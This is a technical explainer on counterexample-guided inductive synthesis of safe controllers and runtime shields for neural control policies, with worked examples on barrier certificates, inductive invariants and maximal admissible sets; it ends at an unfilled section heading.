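# Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis of safe controllers and shields: how it works and what it costs

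## Controllers, shields and safety properties

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) writes programs automatically. One procedure proposes a candidate program, another searches for a case where the candidate fails, and the first uses that case to guide its next proposal. Researchers use CEGIS to build programs that steer drones, vehicles and other physical systems without crashing them. Some of these programs are controllers, which drive the system on their own. Others are shields, small programs that run beside a controller nobody has proved safe, typically a neural network, and replace any of its commands that could lead to harm.

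### States, commands and policies

The usual small example is the inverted pendulum, a weighted rod that stands on a pivot and falls over unless something keeps correcting it. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) uses it to introduce a method that later work calls VRL. The rod and its equations of motion make up the plant, the physical system under control. The state at any moment consists of two numbers, the rod's angle from upright, η, and its angular velocity, ω. The command is a number that gives the corrective push. A policy, or controller, is a function that takes a state and returns a command. A neural policy is computed by a neural network, usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries out commands and adjusts the network to earn more of a numerical reward.

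A digital controller acts at intervals. Every t seconds it reads the state, picks a command and holds that command until the next reading. Zhu and colleagues compute the next state with Euler's method, which takes the current rate of change and assumes that it lasts for the whole interval:

s′ = s + f(s, a) × t

Here s is the present state, a the command, s′ the next state, and f the equations of motion. Applying the rule repeatedly from an initial state s₀ gives a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The rule is an approximation, and Zhu and colleagues warn that it can be a poor one where f is highly non-linear. Any later proofs about the pendulum apply to this model of it.

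The safety property requires that no trajectory from a starting state ever enters an unsafe state. Here, the pendulum may start in any state where η and ω are both between −20° and 20° (with ω in degrees per unit of time). A state is unsafe if η or ω is at least 90° in magnitude. Zhu and colleagues tighten this limit to 30° for a machine like a Segway, which must not swing far.

More generally, a safety property is a requirement that "something bad should never happen", in the words of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017). Any violation shows up after finitely many steps, and nothing later can undo it. Some safety properties depend on past events, such as a rule that a valve, once open, stays open for at least three seconds. Adding a memory of recent events to the state turns these, too, into a set of states to avoid. A requirement that a drone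 eventually reach its destination is not a safety property, because no finite stretch of flight can rule out a later arrival.

### Why test runs do not settle the matter

The obvious way to check a neural policy is to run it many times. Zhu and colleagues tested a network trained under the 90° limit against the 30° limit, using 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each. The pendulum entered the unsafe region 41 times.

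Testing worked there because failures were common. If a fault made only one run in 10,000 fail, a batch of 1,000 runs would miss it about 90% of the time. Larger batches help, but the starting states form a continuum, so any batch leaves out nearly all of them. Each run also covers a finite number of steps, but the safety property must hold indefinitely.

A safety proof must cover all starting states and all future steps together, which is hard for a neural network. Its weights and layers don't correspond to anything in the specification, and its output is a non-linear function of its input. Worse, each command changes the state, which becomes the network's next input, so a proof about one pass through the network covers only one step. Zhu and colleagues found that the leading neural-network verifiers of 2019 were ineffective for a neural controller with complex dynamics over unlimited time.

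The plant can make a general method impossible even without a network. In *UPPAAL COSHY*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) study hybrid systems, which mix smooth motion with sudden jumps, as when a bouncing ball hits the floor. Whether one set of states can ever lead to another is undecidable for hybrid systems in general, meaning that no algorithm answers correctly in every case. Their tool estimates the answer by simulating from sample points, which they acknowledge may miss corner cases.

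### The control loop with a shield in it

Shielding leaves the network unproved and guards its output instead. The loop is short:

```
repeat every t seconds:
    s = current state of the plant
    c = policy(s)
    d = shield(s, c)      # c itself, or a replacement
    send d to the plant
```

The shield has intervened whenever d differs from c. To intervene, it needs a fallback controller that supplies the replacement command and a rule for switching to it. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) gives a complete example, produced for a quadcopter by the paper's system, Aegis. The fallback command is κ = −0.48η − 1.29ω. If the network's command differs from κ by more than 0.59, the shield returns κ; otherwise it lets the network's command through. If η is 0.5 and ω is 0.2, κ is about −0.50. The shield would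 then let through a command of −0.2, but a command of 0.3 is 0.80 away from κ, so the motors would receive −0.50 instead.

VRL's shield for a quadcopter also has a linear fallback, but it uses a different rule for switching. The shield predicts the state the network's command would lead to, evaluates a fifteen-term polynomial there, and switches to the fallback if the value is positive. The polynomial is a barrier certificate, a function whose sign separates the states the fallback controller can reach from the unsafe ones.

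The fallback formula is itself a controller and could fly the quadcopter alone. A safe controller drives the system this way, and its safety proof covers everything the system will do. The reason to keep the network is performance. Zhu and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which a robot under a linear policy could stand up but could not learn to walk efficiently, whereas a well-trained neural policy could. A fallback controller doesn't need to perform as well, since it acts only when the network is about to do something unsafe.

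The tradeoff is that a shield needs more than a proof that its fallback is safe from the starting states. A safe controller reaches only the states its own commands lead to, but a shield may have to take over in a state the network has steered the system into. The switching rule must therefore hand over control while the fallback can still keep the system safe.

That moment can come long before anything looks wrong. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must brake well short of the edge. Their other example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, the outflow may be zero, and the valve must keep each setting for three seconds. Opening the valve can therefore add 6 litres before the controller may close it. Their shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres,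 although a tank at 94 litres breaks no rule. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) calls a state dangerous if the environment can force the system from it into an unsafe state whatever the controller does. A shield has to keep the system out of both dangerous and unsafe states.

In a second arrangement, pre-shielding, the shield gives the policy a list of safe commands before the policy chooses. The policy makes the final choice, but the learning algorithm must be able to accept such a list. A shield placed after the policy, as in the loop above, works even with a network that has already been trained, and the network needs no information about the shield. VRL and Aegis both place the shield after the policy.

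### Three qualities and two costs

Shi and colleagues judge shields by effectiveness, efficiency and permissiveness. An effective shield corrects every unsafe command. An efficient one adds little computing time and memory, which matters on a drone with a small processor and a deadline at every step. A permissive one lets safe commands through. These qualities conflict. For example, a shield that always returned the fallback command would be perfectly effective, but it would never use the network's commands.

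A shield's effectiveness always depends on the model behind it. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mine pump controller. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when methane is present, to avoid an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no command satisfies both rules, and the shield's behaviour is undefined. Könighofer and colleagues likewise note that a shield can keep a system out of a state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly.

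Shi and colleagues observe that needless interventions can make a system less stable, so that it takes longer to settle after a disturbance. Könighofer and colleagues show another harm in a simulation of a delivery drone, where wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course in each cell of a grid. A shield that tolerated no risk of a crash within 20 steps forced the drone to take a long detour around a building and lowered its final reward. Shields that tolerated a risk of 3% or 5% let it fly between the buildings. With them it learned faster than with no shield, but it crashed more often during training than under the strict shield. Such probabilistic shields suit settings where accidents cannot be ruled out entirely. VRL and Aegis aim for absolute shields, which permit no violation within the model.

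A shield's permissiveness is hard to measure by counting overrides. In Zhu and colleagues' pendulum experiment, the shielded system never entered the unsafe region in 1,000 runs, and the shield overrode 414 of 5 million commands. The unshielded runs had 41 violations, so there were about ten overrides for each violation. This ratio does not show how many overrides were needless, because preventing one fall may take several corrections in a row. The safety claim rests on the proof about the fallback controller, since test runs do not prove that the shield is effective.

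*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) divides shielding into an offline phase, in which a computer builds the shield from a model and a safety property, and an online phase, in which the shield runs with the policy. The offline computation includes searching for a program and proving that it is safe. Engineers run it once, before deployment, and can use a large machine. The online computation runs at every control step, on whatever processor the device carries.

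Brorholt and colleagues divide the state space into a grid and store the permitted commands for every cell. Finding the right cell is quick, but a fine grid uses a lot of memory, so their tool does extra work offline to merge neighbouring cells into a decision tree that permits exactly the same commands. Aegis reduces the online cost differently, by replacing VRL's polynomial with a comparison between two commands.

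Shi and colleagues argue that building a shield generally takes fewer resources than formally verifying or exhaustively testing the network. It also requires only the network's inputs and outputs, so it is possible even when a supplier keeps the weights secret. A shield also makes it easier to adapt to new requirements. When Zhu and colleagues tightened the pendulum's limit from 90° to 30°, they built a new shield without changing the network.

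### Where shields come from

Georgescu and colleagues trace shielding to the simplex architecture, in which a dependable safety controller supervises an unreliable one. The automatic construction of shields from logical rules began with hardware. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) addresses circuit designs too complex to verify in full. One example is a traffic light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The controller may use input from pedestrian buttons, car sensors and even the weather, but only three rules are critical: the two roads never have green at the same time, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both have red for an interval before green switches from one road to the other. A shield that enforces these three rules can be built without considering the rest of the design.

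Earlier methods for enforcing rules on running programs halted the program, inserted or suppressed actions, or delayed actions until they proved harmless. None of these suits a reactive system, which must produce an output at every time step, so Bloem and colleagues had the shield correct the output immediately. They also required it to interfere as little as possible, because the original design may have merits that the rules don't cover. For example, a shield that kept all lights red would satisfy the three rules but let no traffic through.

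Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning two years later. A learner finds out what its commands do by trying them, so it needs a shield during training. It still needs one afterwards, because nothing guarantees that it has stopped choosing unsafe commands. The team computed the shield in advance from the safety property and a coarse, finite model of the environment. They treated the environment as an opponent in a game and forbade any command that would let the opponent force a violation. Zhu and colleagues then used CEGIS to build shields for plants with infinitely many states and a continuous range of commands, where no one can list the safe commands state by state.

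Current tools for shielding include Tempest, Uppaal Coshy and Spectra. Tempest handles finite models with probabilities, and Pranger and Könighofer's library TempestPy connects it to common reinforcement-learning software. Uppaal Coshy, by Brorholt and colleagues, handles hybrid systems and works with the learning tool Uppaal Stratego. Georgescu and colleagues use Spectra to derive shields from logical specifications. Pranger and Könighofer report that shielding has still seen little use in reinforcement-learning research. They blame the lack of convenient software, which TempestPy is meant to provide, and the effort and expertise needed to write a formal model of the environment.

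## The CEGIS loop, step by step

Aegis's fallback command for the quadcopter, −0.48η − 1.29ω, is a short formula with two constants. An engineer can choose the form of such a formula and leave the constants blank, creating a template, or sketch. The synthesis problem is then to fill in the blanks so that the finished program meets its specification in every case it may face.

### There exist constants such that for all inputs

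In logical notation, the problem is:

∃k ∀x: F(k, x)

This reads "there exists a k such that, for all x, F holds", where k stands for the blanks and x for everything outside the designer's control, such as the starting state or a gust of wind. F(k, x) is true if the program with constants k behaves correctly on input x. *SynRG* (2020), a paper on synthesizing programs that use arrays, describes CEGIS as a well-known approach to problems of this form.

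Each half of the problem is manageable alone. With k fixed, we look for an x that makes F false, and with a few values of x fixed, we look for a k that makes F true on all of them. If all the variables are true-or-false, a SAT solver can do both searches. It decides whether any values make a logical formula true and, if so, supplies them. An SMT solver does the same for formulas about numbers. A proposed solution to a SAT problem is easy to check by substituting the values. No known algorithm solves every SAT problem quickly, but Bloem, Egly and colleagues (2016) report in *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* that modern solvers handle industrial problems with millions of variables.

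With both quantifiers present, checking a proposed solution requires its own search, because a given k has to work for every x. The "for all" can be removed by writing a separate copy of F for each possible x and requiring all the copies to hold, but twenty true-or-false inputs would already need more than a million copies. Bloem and colleagues note that problems with unrestricted mixtures of the two quantifiers are very likely harder than SAT in a strict mathematical sense. Seshia (2012) notes in *Sciduction* that hardware engineers routinely check whether two circuits compute the same function, but can synthesise a circuit from a given set of components only in very limited settings.

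CEGIS avoids handling both quantifiers at once by replacing "all x" with a short list of particular inputs. It extends the list only when a candidate works on every listed input but fails on another. *On Repair with Probabilistic Attribute Grammars* (2017) identifies the "for all" as the main technical difficulty, since the inputs may range over an infinite domain. Testing a candidate against a finite list only requires evaluating an expression once for each entry.

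### The algorithm

```
store = empty list
repeat:
    k = constants for which F(k, x) holds for every x in store
    if no such k exists: stop and report failure
    x = an input for which F(k, x) is false
    if no such x exists: stop and return k
    add x to store
```

The first search, the synthesis step, is inductive. It generalises from a handful of cases and may well generalise wrongly. The second search, the verification step, is deductive and covers all inputs. *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) explains how a solver carries out verification. The verifier gives the solver the negation of the specification, with the candidate filled in. If no input satisfies the negation, the candidate is correct on every input. Otherwise, the input values the solver finds are the counterexample.

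The loop ends with a proof whether it succeeds or fails. If no k works for the inputs in the store, then no k works for all inputs. This proof of failure covers only the chosen template, so a different template might still succeed.

Bloem and colleagues describe a version that keeps a growing formula instead of a list. After each failure, it adds the condition F(k, x), with the failing value substituted for x and k left as an unknown. Because the algorithm only adds conditions, the solver can keep what it deduced from the earlier ones.

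The method comes from work on program sketching. Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues published it in *Combinatorial sketching for finite programs* (2006), and Solar-Lezama's doctoral thesis, *Program Synthesis by Sketching*, followed in 2008. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) describes the original setting, in which the programmer supplies a partial program and a complete reference program that the finished version must match. Suppose the reference program multiplies x by 5, and the sketch is 2ʰx + x, which a processor can compute by shifting bits and adding. The input x = 0 rules out nothing, since the sketch gives 0 for every h. The input x = 1 requires 2ʰ + 1 = 5, so h must be 2.

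Controller synthesis has the same structure. The plant is the part of the program that already exists, and the controller is the gap. Seshia observes that CEGIS works well where verifying a program is much easier than synthesising one, because the loop calls the verifier in every round. This is true of sketching small programs without loops, but in 2012 he counted control of hybrid systems among the problems that would be difficult for CEGIS, since verification there itself takes a lot of computation.

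### A controller for a one-dimensional plant

A plant with a single number as its state is small enough to solve by hand. Its equation of motion is:

x′ = 1.2x + u + d

Without control, the state x grows by a fifth at each step. The controller sets the command u, which must stay between −0.8 and 0.8. The disturbance d can take any value between −0.1 and 0.1 and isn't available to the controller in advance. The state may start anywhere between −1 and 1 and must stay in that range. The template is u = −kx, which pushes the state back towards zero in proportion to its distance from zero.

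Substituting the template into the equation gives x′ = (1.2 − k)x + d. The specification F has two requirements, for every x between −1 and 1 and every permitted d:

- the command stays within its limit: |kx| ≤ 0.8
- the next state is safe: |(1.2 − k)x + d| ≤ 1

A controller that passes keeps the state in the range for one step and therefore, by induction, at every later step. In this example, the store records only the requirement that failed and the x and d at which it failed, to show where each limit on k comes from.

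In **round 1**, the store is empty, so the synthesiser can propose any k. It proposes k = 0, a controller that does nothing. The verifier returns x = 1 and d = 0.1, for which the next state is 1.3. With control gain k, the next state from that point is 1.3 − k, which is at most 1 only if k is at least 0.3.

In **round 2**, the synthesiser proposes k = 1.2. This cancels the plant's own growth, so the next state is just d. But at x = 1 the command is −1.2, which exceeds the limit of 0.8 in magnitude, so k must be at most 0.8.

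**In round 3**, the synthesiser proposes k = 0.5, which lies between the two limits. The verifier finds no failure, because the command never exceeds 0.5 in magnitude and the next state, 0.7x + d, has magnitude at most 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. The loop stops and returns u = −0.5x.

The two failures ruled out every k below 0.3 and every k above 0.8. Testing values one at a time could never rule out all of these, because there are infinitely many. A synthesiser that applied both requirements at x = 1, as the pseudocode does, would have found both limits from the first failure and skipped the second round. The number of rounds therefore depends partly on how much the synthesiser derives from each counterexample.

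The template made this generalisation possible. Without one, the synthesiser could answer the first counterexample with a lookup table that pushes back at exactly x = 1 and does nothing elsewhere. The table passes the stored case but fails at x = 0.99. Fixing that state would still leave a failure at x = 0.98, and so on without end. Seshia points out that, in general, a learning procedure with no restriction on its answers has no basis for generalising beyond its examples.

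A template can also be too narrow. Suppose the engineer had chosen a constant command, u = c. At x = 1 and d = 0.1, the next state is safe only if c is at most −0.3. At x = −1 and d = −0.1, it is safe only if c is at least 0.3. No c satisfies both conditions, so after these two counterexamples the loop correctly reports failure, although u = −0.5x would have worked.

### When the loop stops

A failed candidate never comes up again, because the store contains an input that excludes it. Each counterexample is also new, because the candidate had already passed every input in the store. Each failed round therefore uses up one candidate and one input. If there are finitely many candidates or finitely many inputs, the loop must end, either with a correct program or with a proof that the template contains none. This holds for the true-or-false variables that Bloem and colleagues consider.

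The argument fails for real numbers, as the same plant shows when the synthesiser and the verifier both make unlucky choices. Suppose the synthesiser always proposes the smallest non-negative k that the store allows, perhaps to save power. With k = 0 and d = 0.1, every state above 0.75 leads out of the safe range. The verifier may return any of these states, so suppose it returns 0.875, halfway between 0.75 and 1. That counterexample only requires k to be at least 0.171, so the synthesiser proposes 0.171. This value fails for every state above 0.875, and the verifier again returns the halfway point. The next candidates are 0.24, 0.271 and 0.286. They approach 0.3 without reaching it, so the loop runs for ever, even though any k from 0.3 to 0.8 would be correct.

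There are several ways to avoid this. If the verifier returned the worst violation, it would pick x = 1 immediately, and the next candidate, 0.3, would pass. If the synthesiser proposed values from the middle of the remaining range, it would soon propose one between 0.3 and 0.8. The second remedy depends on having an interval of correct values. If the command limit were 0.3, only k = 0.3 would be correct, and the proposals could approach it indefinitely without reaching it.

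The engineer can also restrict k to multiples of 0.01 between 0 and 2, which makes the set of candidates finite and guarantees that the loop ends. However, the loop may then report failure when a correct k lies between two grid points. Computer numbers are already finite in number without this grid, but a single 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible values, too many for a guarantee based on exhausting them to be useful in practice. *SynRG* restricts the inputs instead. It replaces the infinite domain in a specification with a small finite one, solves that easier problem and then generalises the answer.

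Some synthesis problems are undecidable, so a CEGIS loop for them may never terminate. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) uses a counterexample-driven loop to find one solution that covers every value of a parameter, such as the upper bound on an integer. The paper proves that this problem is undecidable even when an algorithm exists for each value separately.

### Whether some counterexamples are better than others

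In the creeping example, the loop would have succeeded with a better counterexample. This suggests that choosing counterexamples well might let the loop solve whole classes of problems that it could not solve with an ordinary verifier. *Are There Good Mistakes?* (Jha and Seshia, 2014) investigates this possibility mathematically.

They represent a program as a set of natural numbers, each encoding one behaviour the program permits. One program in an infinite family is the target. The synthesiser receives the target's permitted numbers one at a time, in any order, and each eventually appears. It also receives counterexamples, which are numbers that its current candidate permits and the target does not. The synthesiser solves the family if it settles on the target after finitely many steps, whichever program in the family that is. It need not be able to tell that it has settled, so this is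 a weaker requirement than an engineer would set for a safety tool.

In the first variant, the verifier always returns the smallest counterexample. In Jha and Seshia's example, the target program accepts a point with whole-number coordinates if it lies in the rectangle with corners at (−1, −1) and (1, 1). The synthesiser has to find the four sides, and its first candidate accepts every point. If "smallest" means closest to the origin, the counterexamples could be (0, 2), (0, −2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0), which immediately mark out the rectangle. An ordinary verifier might instead return (500, 700), which is much less informative.

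Even so, they prove that the loop can solve exactly the same families with either verifier, because the synthesiser can work out the smallest counterexample itself. Suppose the ordinary verifier returns the number 700 for some candidate. The synthesiser then submits trial programs that each permit only one of the numbers the candidate permits, starting from the smallest. The first program that the verifier rejects contains the smallest counterexample. This takes at most a few hundred extra calls and very little memory. The result concerns only which programs the loop can find. The 2014 paper leaves open whether smallest counterexamples would let it finish in fewer rounds.

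The theorem also depends on being able to count upwards from zero, which is impossible with real-valued states. When k = 0 and d = 0.1, the failing positive states are all those above 0.75, and that set has no smallest member. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the choice of counterexample is unimportant for a physical plant, and in the creeping example that choice determined whether a particular synthesiser ever finished.

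In the second variant, a counterexample must be smaller than some permitted number the synthesiser has already received, and Jha and Seshia call such counterexamples history-bounded. The idea comes from debugging, where a failure close to a known correct run is easier to diagnose. Similarly, engineers in industry often simulate a design only for as long as its longest known good run.

This restriction makes some families unsolvable. The paper's example is the family of programs that permit exactly the numbers from 0 up to some limit. Any number that a candidate wrongly permits is larger than everything the target permits, so the restricted verifier can never return it. With an ordinary verifier, the synthesiser can try the limits 0, 1, 2 and so on until a counterexample appears, then go back one. The example has a gap, because a synthesiser could ignore counterexamples and always guess that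 the limit is the largest permitted number it has received. Adding a program that permits every number to the family closes the gap. After receiving the numbers 0 to 50, the synthesiser needs a counterexample above 50 to tell whether the target's limit is 50 or it permits every number, and the restricted verifier cannot supply one.

The restriction also makes some other families solvable when the synthesiser has too little memory to store all the permitted numbers it has received. Suppose it determines only late on that the target is finite, after discarding numbers required for the solution. It can submit trial programs containing ever larger numbers already known to be wrong. The restricted verifier returns each one as a counterexample as long as it is below the largest permitted number received so far. When the verifier returns nothing, the synthesiser has found an upper bound. It can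 then test every number below the bound and recover the whole list. An ordinary verifier rejects wrong numbers of any size, so its answers don't reveal this bound.

So when memory is limited, neither form dominates the other. In their 2015 paper, Jha and Seshia add that history-bounded counterexamples lose their advantage when memory is unlimited, because the synthesiser can keep everything it receives. They are then strictly worse than ordinary counterexamples. The loop in the pseudocode keeps its whole store, so if the theory carries over to it, limiting the size of counterexamples could only reduce what it can solve. Jha and Seshia also find that a verifier that looks only for failures below a fixed size, as many bug-finding tools do, is strictly weaker than an unrestricted one.

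### Two similar loops

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) has a similar name and structure, but it verifies a finished system by refining a model of it. Because the full system is too complicated to analyse, the tool builds a simpler, abstract model that permits everything the real system can do and possibly more. If the model is safe, so is the system. If the model has a failure, the tool checks whether the real system can reproduce it. If it can, the fault is genuine. Otherwise the failure is spurious, and the tool refines the model to exclude it. Seshia treats CEGAR as a kind of synthesis in which the model is what gets synthesised.

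A crude model of the finished controller u = −0.5x might specify only that the command lies between −0.5 and 0.5, without linking it to the state. That model allows a command of 0.5 at x = 1, which would send the state to 1.8, although the real controller's command there is −0.5. The tool could then divide the states into bands 0.25 wide and record the possible commands for each band. In the top band, from 0.75 to 1, the command is between −0.5 and −0.375, so the next state is at most 0.925. The other bands are also safe, which completes the proof. This process changes the model of the controller and leaves k at 0.5, whereas CEGIS changes k and keeps the model of the plant fixed.

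Retraining a neural network on its own failures also looks like CEGIS. A team trains a policy, runs it in simulation, adds the starting states from which it crashed to the training data, and trains again. One difference is that the learning step in CEGIS has to produce a candidate that passes every stored case, whereas training usually reduces an average error. A retrained network may therefore handle the new failures and still crash on some old ones. Jha and Seshia draw the same contrast between formal synthesis, which aims to match a specification exactly, and conventional machine learning, which tolerates some errors.

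The more serious difference is that the retraining loop stops when the simulations turn up no more crashes, so it can miss a rare fault, as any set of test runs can. In the one-dimensional plant, k = 0.29 is unsafe, but it fails only when x is near the edge of the range and d is close to its limit in the same direction. If x and d are drawn at random, that happens about once in 3,600 trials. A verifier that covers every x and d would find the fault in the first round.

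A tool described as CEGIS may or may not prove that its output is correct. Jha and Seshia distinguish two kinds of verifier query. The first returns a counterexample if the verifier can find one, and the second also establishes correctness when there is none. Their definition of CEGIS requires only the first, because some published systems work on problems where full verification is undecidable. A controller from such a system has passed a search for failures, possibly a thorough one, but it is proven safe only if the verifier always finds a counterexample when one exists.

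## How the verifier proves safety for all time

A controller's specification covers infinitely long trajectories, which no computer can simulate in full. For u = −0.5x, checking one step was enough, because every safe state x leads to a next state, 0.7x + d, of magnitude at most 0.8, which is also safe. For larger plants, the verifier looks for a set of safe states from which every step leads back into the set.

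### Inductive invariants

Such a set is an inductive invariant. Zhu and colleagues give three conditions for one:

- it contains every starting state
- it contains no unsafe state
- from any state in it, one step under the controller leads to another state in it

If there is a disturbance, the last condition must hold for every permitted value of it. Every trajectory then starts inside the set and stays there, so it never becomes unsafe.

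For u = −0.5x, the set of all safe states happens to be an invariant. Usually it isn't. Take a cart on a short track, with position p and velocity v, under the controller u = −p − 2v:

p′ = p + v
v′ = v + u = −p − v

Both p and v must stay between −1 and 1. A cart at p = 0.9 with v = 0.5 is safe, but its next position is 1.4, so the set of all safe states fails the third condition. Also requiring p + v to lie between −1 and 1 removes that state. The smaller set passes because the next position is p + v, the next velocity is −(p + v), and their sum is 0.

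An invariant may also include states that the system never reaches. If x starts between −0.2 and 0.2, then under u = −0.5x it stays between −1/3 and 1/3, but the range from −1 to 1 is still an invariant. The verifier therefore doesn't have to calculate exactly which states are reachable.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate describes an invariant by the sign of a function E:

- E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s
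- E(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s
- if E(s) ≤ 0, then E(s′) ≤ 0 for every possible next state s′

The invariant is the set of states where E is zero or negative. For the controller u = −0.5x, the function E(x) = x² − 1 works because it is positive exactly where |x| exceeds 1, and after a step from any safe state it is at most 0.8² − 1 = −0.36.

Many tools use a stricter condition than this. Zhu and colleagues require E(s′) − E(s) ≤ 0, so that E never rises. Our safe controller fails this test because, from x = 0, a disturbance of 0.1 moves the state to 0.1 and raises E from −1 to −0.99, which is still well below zero.

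No other polynomial, of any degree, meets the stricter condition, so a search for one would fail even though the controller is safe. The disturbance can move the state from 0 to any point y between −0.1 and 0.1, and on the next step it can move the state back to 0. If E never rises, it must therefore have the same value at y as at 0. A polynomial that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere, so E can't be positive on the unsafe states and non-positive on the starting states.

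A failed search for a certificate therefore doesn't show that a controller is unsafe, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. This kind of verification never approves an unsafe controller, but it is incomplete, meaning that it may fail to approve a safe one.

The stricter condition makes the computation easier. If two functions satisfy it, so does any weighted average of them, so the search is a convex problem, which solvers handle well. The original third condition lacks this property. A compromise is to require E(s′) ≤ λE(s), where λ is a positive number chosen in advance. This ensures that E(s′) is at most zero whenever E(s) is, and weighted averages of functions that satisfy the requirement still satisfy it. The function x² − 1 satisfies this requirement with λ = 0.98 but not with λ = 1, which is the stricter condition.

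Similar conditions for plants that move continuously use the rate of change of E instead of the difference between steps. *Pegasus* (2020), a paper on a tool for generating invariants, traces their development. Prajna and Jadbabaie's original version did not let E rise at all, and Kong and colleagues later allowed a rate of up to λE. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) relaxed the condition more generally. Its method found more certificates than an earlier one, some of lower degree, but took longer.

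Another relaxation, from *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), lets E rise by up to ε in a single step, provided that after k steps it is no higher than before. E must then exceed (k − 1)ε at every unsafe state. This condition is for plants without disturbance. It would not help a polynomial certificate for u = −0.5x, because the disturbance can take the state from 0 to y in k steps and back in another k.

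### Finding the polynomial

To search for a certificate, the user chooses a template for E, usually a sum of all products of the state variables up to some degree, each with an unknown coefficient. The search must then find coefficients that make the conditions hold for all states. This is the same "there exists, for all" problem as the search for a controller. Sum-of-squares programming solves it without testing individual states.

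A polynomial is a sum of squares if it equals a sum of squares of other polynomials. It then can't be negative for any values of its variables. This identity proves that u = −0.5x keeps x in range:

1 − (0.7x + d)² = (0.7x − d)² + 0.98(1 − x²) + 2(0.01 − d²)

Multiplying out both sides confirms the identity. The left side is −E(x′). On the right, the first term is a square, the second is non-negative when |x| ≤ 1, and the third is non-negative when |d| ≤ 0.1, so E(x′) is at most zero for every permitted x and d. Since 0.98(1 − x²) equals −0.98E(x), the identity also proves the compromise condition with λ = 0.98.

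Ren and Zhao (2026) explain in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* how a computer finds such squares. The computer writes the polynomial as mᵀWm, where m is a list of simple terms and W is a symmetric table of numbers called the Gram matrix. The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some such W is positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀWv is never negative for any list of numbers v. For (0.7x − d)², the list is (x, d), and W has 0.49 and 1 on its diagonal and −0.7 in the other two places. Finding W is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem for which standard software exists.

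The search also had to find the multipliers 0.98 and 2. In larger problems they can be polynomials that are sums of squares. If the coefficients of E are also unknown, the term 0.98(1 − x²) becomes a product of two unknowns and the problem is no longer convex. Ren and Zhao note that such problems are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all of them quickly. Fixing the multipliers in advance makes the problem convex again but rules out any certificate that needs different ones. The search also can't find some certificates because some polynomials are never negative but aren't sums of squares.

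An SMT solver can instead take one particular E and look for a state that breaks a condition. If we gave it x² − 1 and the stricter condition, it could return x = 0 and d = 0.1. Wooding and colleagues point out that an SMT solver can restrict the step condition to states where E is at most zero, which is all the proof needs, whereas sum-of-squares tools often apply it to every state for simplicity. An SMT solver also accepts functions that aren't polynomials, including neural networks. It can search for E's coefficients as well, but checking a finished candidate takes less computation.

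### Exact answers for linear plants

If the plant and the controller are both linear and there is no disturbance, the verifier can often calculate exactly which starting states are safe for ever. These states form the maximal output admissible set. Ossareh and Kolmanovsky (2023), in *On Complexity Bounds for the Maximal Admissible Set of Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, define it as:

{x₀ : CAᵗx₀ ∈ Y for all t ≥ 0}

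Here x₀ is the starting state, the matrix A turns each state into the next, C picks out the quantities that have limits, and Y is the set of their permitted values.

The definition has infinitely many conditions, one for each step, but often only the first few matter. For the cart, we start with the limits on p and v. The condition for one step later is that p + v lies between −1 and 1. We check whether it excludes any states by maximising p + v over the current set. This is a linear program, meaning that the objective and constraints are all linear. The maximum is 2, which is above the limit of 1, so the condition excludes some states and we add it to the set. After two steps, the position and velocity are both 0 from any start, so the next conditions exclude nothing and the calculation stops. The result is the invariant we found earlier. *Computation of the maximal invariant set of discrete-time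 linear systems* (2019) writes each round as Oₖ₊₁ = Oₖ ∩ {x : Ax ∈ Oₖ} and extends the method to constraints that aren't convex.

Gilbert and Tan, who developed the theory of these sets, proved that the calculation ends if the system settles to zero by itself and its full state can be determined from the constrained quantities over time. The number of steps isn't known in advance, but Ossareh and Kolmanovsky give upper bounds. They also show that a stable plant with one state variable and symmetric limits needs no extra conditions. This applies to the plant under u = −0.5x if its disturbance is removed.

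Aegis uses this set to verify the controller. If the set contains every starting state, the controller is safe for the linear model. Any starting state outside the set is a counterexample. In the pendulum example of Shi and colleagues, the first controller's set did not include the corner where the angle is 20° and the angular velocity is 20° per second, so Aegis adjusted the controller until the set contained every starting state.

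The calculation may also never finish. Suppose each step rotates the state about the origin by an angle that never returns it to the same place, and the limits form a square. The safe starting states then fill a disc, which no finite number of straight edges can describe. Aegis produces no shield when the calculation fails, though Shi and colleagues report that this never happened in their experiments.

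If Y includes limits on the command, the set leaves out any state from which the controller's command would exceed them, even if the system would stay safe with the motor delivering its maximum. *Finite-Time Computation of Polyhedral Input-Saturated Output-Admissible Sets* (2023) calculates a set that allows the command to be clipped at its limits, and in its numerical examples this set can be significantly larger.

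### Lyapunov functions and control barrier functions

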